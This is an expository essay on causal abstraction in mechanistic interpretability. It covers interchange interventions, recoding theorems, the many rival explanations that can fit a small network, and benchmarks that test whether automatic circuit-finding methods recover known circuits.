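Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, X, Y and Z. Suppose the candidate algorithm adds X and Y, stores the result as P, and then adds Z. A probe has found P in a group of units.

To test whether certain units hold P, the sum of the first two numbers, the experimenter picks a base input, say 2, 3, 5, and a source input, say 3, 5, 9. They run the network on the source input, record the values of those units, and copy them into a run on the base input. Then they make the same swap in the algorithm. P becomes 8 instead of 5, so the algorithm's answer changes from 10 to 13. If the units hold P, the network should also answer 13.

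This is an interchange intervention. Inside the network it's the same operation as activation patching, but the algorithm supplies an exact prediction. With these inputs, each possibility gives a different answer:

| What the copied units hold | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| None of the numbers | 10 |
| X | 11 |
| Y | 12 |
| X + Y | 13 |
| Z | 14 |
| X + Z | 15 |
| Y + Z | 16 |
| X + Y + Z | 17 |

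Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. What counts as a good score depends on the task. If the inputs are random numbers from 1 to 10, swapping units that hold only X would give the candidate's answer one time in ten, when the two inputs have the same Y. With yes-or-no answers, a wrong candidate can match the network half the time by chance.

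The swap can't show whether the network has already added X and Y, because units that store them separately would also give 13. The experimenter has to test for X on its own to find out, just as a probe for the first price could distinguish a stored list from a running total.

*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applied interchange interventions to GPT-2 small as it summed three numbers from 1 to 10. It compared five candidate algorithms, in which the model has so far added nothing, one of the three possible pairs, or all three numbers. The case illustrates the problem of candidates that are only partly faithful to the model.

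### The formal definition

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, define causal abstraction with two translations. One, $\tau$, turns a state of the network $\mathcal{L}$ into a state of the algorithm $\mathcal{H}$. The other, $\omega$, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. For every intervention $i$ in a chosen set,

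$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

In the three-number case, this means that swapping the units and reading off the network's state gives the same result as swapping P and running the algorithm.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a three-stage procedure for testing whether a network implements an algorithm: write down a candidate algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network, and check the match with interchange interventions. The paper applies this procedure to LSTM and BERT models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats activation patching and ablation as special cases of the same theory.

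*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that a network and an algorithm can agree under every intervention without each variable having a definite place in the network. A stricter condition, constructive abstraction, requires each variable to have its own group of units, with no overlap between groups.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons. Distributed alignment search, the method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), therefore rotates the axes of the activations and gives each variable its own group of rotated axes. It learns the rotation that makes the network's answers match the algorithm's after values are swapped between inputs. Csordás and colleagues' test for position subspaces in the GRU also used a learned rotation.

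Recoding can change what a system appears to compute. Geiger and colleagues give an example in which the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both unmatched. The natural algorithm checks the left pair, checks the right pair, and compares the results. Another circuit checks the left pair in one unit and computes the final answer directly in another, so no unit holds the result for the right pair. But the right pair is matched exactly when the two units agree. If we recode the second unit as "agrees with the first", the circuit formally implements the natural algorithm. An experimenter would have to flip both original units to change the result for the left pair alone.

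### Any algorithm, given a flexible enough map

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, took this to its limit. They proved that if any reversible recoding of each layer is allowed, every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
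- In every layer, each possible output has some setting of the activations that produces it.
- The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that use values the network or algorithm could reach through swaps between real inputs. The proof builds the recoding one layer at a time. The activations identify the input, so the recoding can calculate the algorithm's variable from them and store it in one coordinate. The spare coordinates preserve everything else. After a swap changes that coordinate, the reverse recoding maps the result to activations from which the rest of the network produces the algorithm's answer. The recoding therefore performs the algorithm's computation, and the network only has to keep its inputs distinct.

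Pimentel and colleagues raised this problem about probes, and interventions were supposed to solve it. Exact counters are again an exception, because they can map different inputs to the same state.

Sutter and colleagues then tried to learn such recodings. They trained a small network on a version of the matching-pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers. With rotations, the accuracy of the natural algorithm dropped substantially in the third layer. With a flexible non-linear recoding, it was nearly perfect in every layer, so the apparent location of the variables depended on the recoding. Even a network with random weights reached over 80%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

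Another experiment tested Pythia language models on sentences like "Ana met Ben, and Ben gave the keys to", where the next word should be "Ana". The candidate algorithm records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA and uses this to choose the answer. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, learned the task. The non-linear recoding matched the algorithm to models of all four sizes, and the match was perfect when their weights were still random. Those random networks violate the assumption that the network solves the task.

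Recoding failed in two important cases. A candidate that copies the first object stayed at around 50% with every kind of recoding, probably because the non-linear recoding was too small. The learned recoding for the language models also did badly when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. The theorem guarantees that a suitable recoding exists, but not that researchers can learn it from limited data or that what they learn will work on new inputs.

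### Thousands of explanations of one small network

Rival explanations can also come from sources other than flexible recodings. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three units each and computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

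There are several ways to build XOR from simpler steps. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that both inputs aren't 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and accept either case. Méloux and colleagues count 56 such formulas that could fit a network of this depth.

"Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?" reports two searches for explanations of a network that computes XOR. The first started from the network and looked for circuits that still computed XOR with everything else removed, then for logic gates that matched each unit's activity. It found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. The second started from two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that passed every interchange intervention. It found 159 perfect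 matches, including some for each algorithm.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 in the search that began with algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation in the circuit-first search, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match in the algorithm-first search. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

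These totals overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations, but a network can contain more than one copy of a variable, as the agreement LSTM did with its ten short-range units. XOR also has only four possible inputs, apart from the small amount of noise they added, so there are few cases where rival algorithms could give different outputs. Neither point accounts for the perfect matches for two different algorithms in one network.

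They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could continue into each of these.

### What would narrow the field

One reply is to allow only simple recodings, such as rotations, in which case Sutter and colleagues' theorem no longer applies. In their largest language model, accuracy with a rotation rose roughly as the model got better at the task, whereas the most flexible recoding was almost perfectly accurate throughout training.

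However, restricting the search to linear subspaces assumes that networks store variables linearly, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Such a search ruled out the onion code in the 64-unit GRUs. The risk may be smaller in pretrained large language models, since Geiger and colleagues know of no case in which one demonstrably stores a causal variable non-linearly. The restriction also doesn't guarantee a single answer. Méloux and colleagues found perfect matches for two algorithms without rotating anything.

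Testing on new inputs is more useful because it exposes recodings that have only memorised their training examples, as the failure on unfamiliar names shows. Geiger and colleagues also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who used variables found with linear methods to predict whether a model would handle variants of a task, such as prices in a different currency.

The forum post *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* shows that an abstraction can be correct on a limited range of inputs and predict wrongly beyond it. For instance, a network that adds three numbers but can't go above 30 looks like plain addition as long as no number exceeds 10. Wider tests would expose the difference, but they wouldn't separate two algorithms that always agree, such as one that keeps a running total of spending and one that tracks the money left.

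A third option is to require an explanation to account for the whole network, including the parts outside the proposed circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest this but didn't apply it when they counted explanations, so it's unclear how many would qualify. The requirement would at least exclude circuits that ignore units with a real effect on the answer.

Geiger and colleagues no longer seek a single algorithm at this level. They connect Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an older philosophical debate. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that loose definitions of computation let almost any physical system run almost any program. David Chalmers replied that each part of the program must correspond to a part of the system, with matching causal relations. That requirement does not block the new theorem, because the recoding can supply the parts.

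They respond by keeping a minimal notion of implementation, under which a network may well implement every algorithm for its task, and setting a higher standard for explanations. With any causal abstraction, an experimenter knows how to control the network in the algorithm's terms. A good explanation should also let the experimenter predict what the network will do on new inputs and after further training. They expect this standard to favour simple, general algorithms whose variables are "native" to how the network works.

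This seems right about what researchers want, but they still have to do the hardest part, which is determining which variables are native. The best explanation may also depend on its purpose. For example, an algorithm that predicts errors on long inputs may not be the one that predicts the effect of more training.

So none of the replies guarantees a single algorithm. Allowing only simple recodings and testing on new inputs would together rule out most of the artificial matches, but ruling out the rest depends on assumptions that papers often don't state. *Position* (2026) argues that papers should state them. For example, researchers who use patching usually assume that copying activations doesn't switch on a pathway that the network would not normally use.

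### Candidates nobody has written down

Researchers test far fewer algorithms than could fit the evidence. Veldhoen and colleagues compared two strategies for the arithmetic GRU, and Li and colleagues compared four for tracking permutations. A probe needs a target variable, and an interchange intervention needs an algorithm to supply predictions, so both methods can only compare algorithms that someone has already thought of. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose these candidates.

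A candidate algorithm can score highly because it resembles the one the network uses. In the arithmetic GRU, the correlation of 0.95 for the cumulative total leaves about a tenth of the variance unexplained. The rest could be noise, or the network could be following a third procedure that usually gives similar totals. Hupkes's later revision, which uses a stack only after a minus, shows that a better candidate can turn up after the main comparison seems settled.

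The definition of causal abstraction doesn't help much here because it's all or nothing and, as *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* points out, can't grade partial explanations. But it would be a mistake to always prefer the closest fit. If a network makes one systematic error, an algorithm that includes the error will match it better than one that doesn't. Geiger and colleagues argue that the algorithm without the error may still explain more, since it lets us say that the network gets that input wrong.

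*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) tries to learn the high-level algorithm from the network instead of specifying it in advance. It proves that an existing method can do this under certain assumptions, and tests the method on simulated systems and on a network that does arithmetic. It also notes that objectives of this kind usually have many equivalent solutions, so learning the algorithm automatically usually doesn't single one out either.

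### Networks built to run a known program

To find out how often these methods are right, researchers need networks whose algorithms they already know. A tool called Tracr compiles a program into the weights of a transformer, but most of those weights are zero, which makes the result a poor stand-in for a trained network. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) used compiled programs as templates and trained new transformers to give the same answers as their templates under matching interchange interventions.

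Even with perfect interchange accuracy, parts of the network with no role in the program still affected the answer. This can happen if, say, the output is $a + u - v$, where $a$ carries the program's result and $u$ and $v$ are equal on every input. Swapping $a$ gives the predicted answer, but swapping $u$ alone also changes the output. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for such effects, which largely removed them under interchange interventions. Some effects returned when the researchers set units to zero, so even these networks may not be running only their programs.

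They then ran five automatic circuit-finding methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC, which removes connections one by one and checks the effect, did significantly better than three of the others. It was statistically indistinguishable from the fourth, EAP-IG, which estimates each connection's effect from gradients. An earlier comparison on circuits people had worked out by hand found little difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here.

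Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, used ten of these benchmark networks to test the scores themselves. They ran four methods 30 times per network and made every circuit the same size as the built-in one. This table shows how often the circuits gave the same answer as the whole network on new inputs, with the number of distinct circuits in brackets:

| Benchmark task | Built-in circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Edge-SP |
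|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 100% | 25.8% (30) | 100% (30) | 97.2% (5) | 99.97% (30) |
| 2 | 97.8% | 99.7% (30) | 100% (30) | 98.5% (16) | 99.4% (30) |
| 111 | 97.3% | 97.1% (30) | 99.8% (30) | 97.8% (30) | 99.5% (30) |

On six of the ten tasks, EAP-IG returned 30 distinct circuits whose agreement with the network's behaviour averaged 100%. Some of them may differ by only a few connections. Still, matching the network's behaviour isn't enough to identify the built-in circuit, and on tasks 2 and 111 several methods found circuits that matched the behaviour better than the built-in one did.

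Researchers usually choose between circuits with a faithfulness score. They replace the signals from outside the circuit and measure how closely the output probabilities match those of the intact network. Geng and colleagues compared circuits of equal size from the same method and checked how often the one with the better score gave fewer matching answers on new inputs. When the replacement signals came from other inputs, this happened in 2.5% to 16.2% of pairs on the benchmark networks, depending on the method, and in 13.2% to 24.4% on four tasks in ordinary language models. Replacing signals with zeros gave much worse results. On one benchmark task, the worse circuit then had the better score in 71.7% of comparisons between the built-in circuit and an altered copy, and the other circuit gave more matching answers by 61 percentage points on average.

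Geng and colleagues attribute the ranking errors to the replacement signals, which make a circuit operate under unfamiliar conditions. In 96 of 100 selected errors, restoring some of the original signals reversed the ranking, including on new inputs. Because they tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, this result shows that the surrounding signals can determine the ranking, but it doesn't show which signals a fair test should restore.

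For ordinary language models, the closest thing to a correct answer is a circuit that people have worked out by hand. *CircuitKIT* (2026) compared automatic methods with a standard set of 15 attention heads from the published circuit for the "Ana and Ben" task in GPT-2 small. Three methods related to EAP found 9 or 10 of the heads, and ACDC found 2. All three EAP methods had a perfect score when the researchers patched their circuits. When the researchers instead set everything outside the circuit to zero, the method that found 10 heads scored only 0.217, while the other two scored 0.883 and 0.698. The published circuit may also be incomplete, and according to *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), no established way is known to obtain a unique or provably correct circuit for a real transformer. Building models with known circuits is hard too. In the same paper, only 8 of 30 compiled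 programs passed the checks after being retrained with Gupta and colleagues' method.

All these scores measure whether a method finds the right parts, not how often a researcher who starts with several candidate algorithms ends up with the right one. The networks are also transformers, which have no recurrent gates or memory cells. Lan and colleagues' hand-built LSTM counter would be a good first test case. An experimenter who didn't know how it worked could probe its cells and gates, test several candidate algorithms with interchange interventions, and see whether the results favored exact counting.
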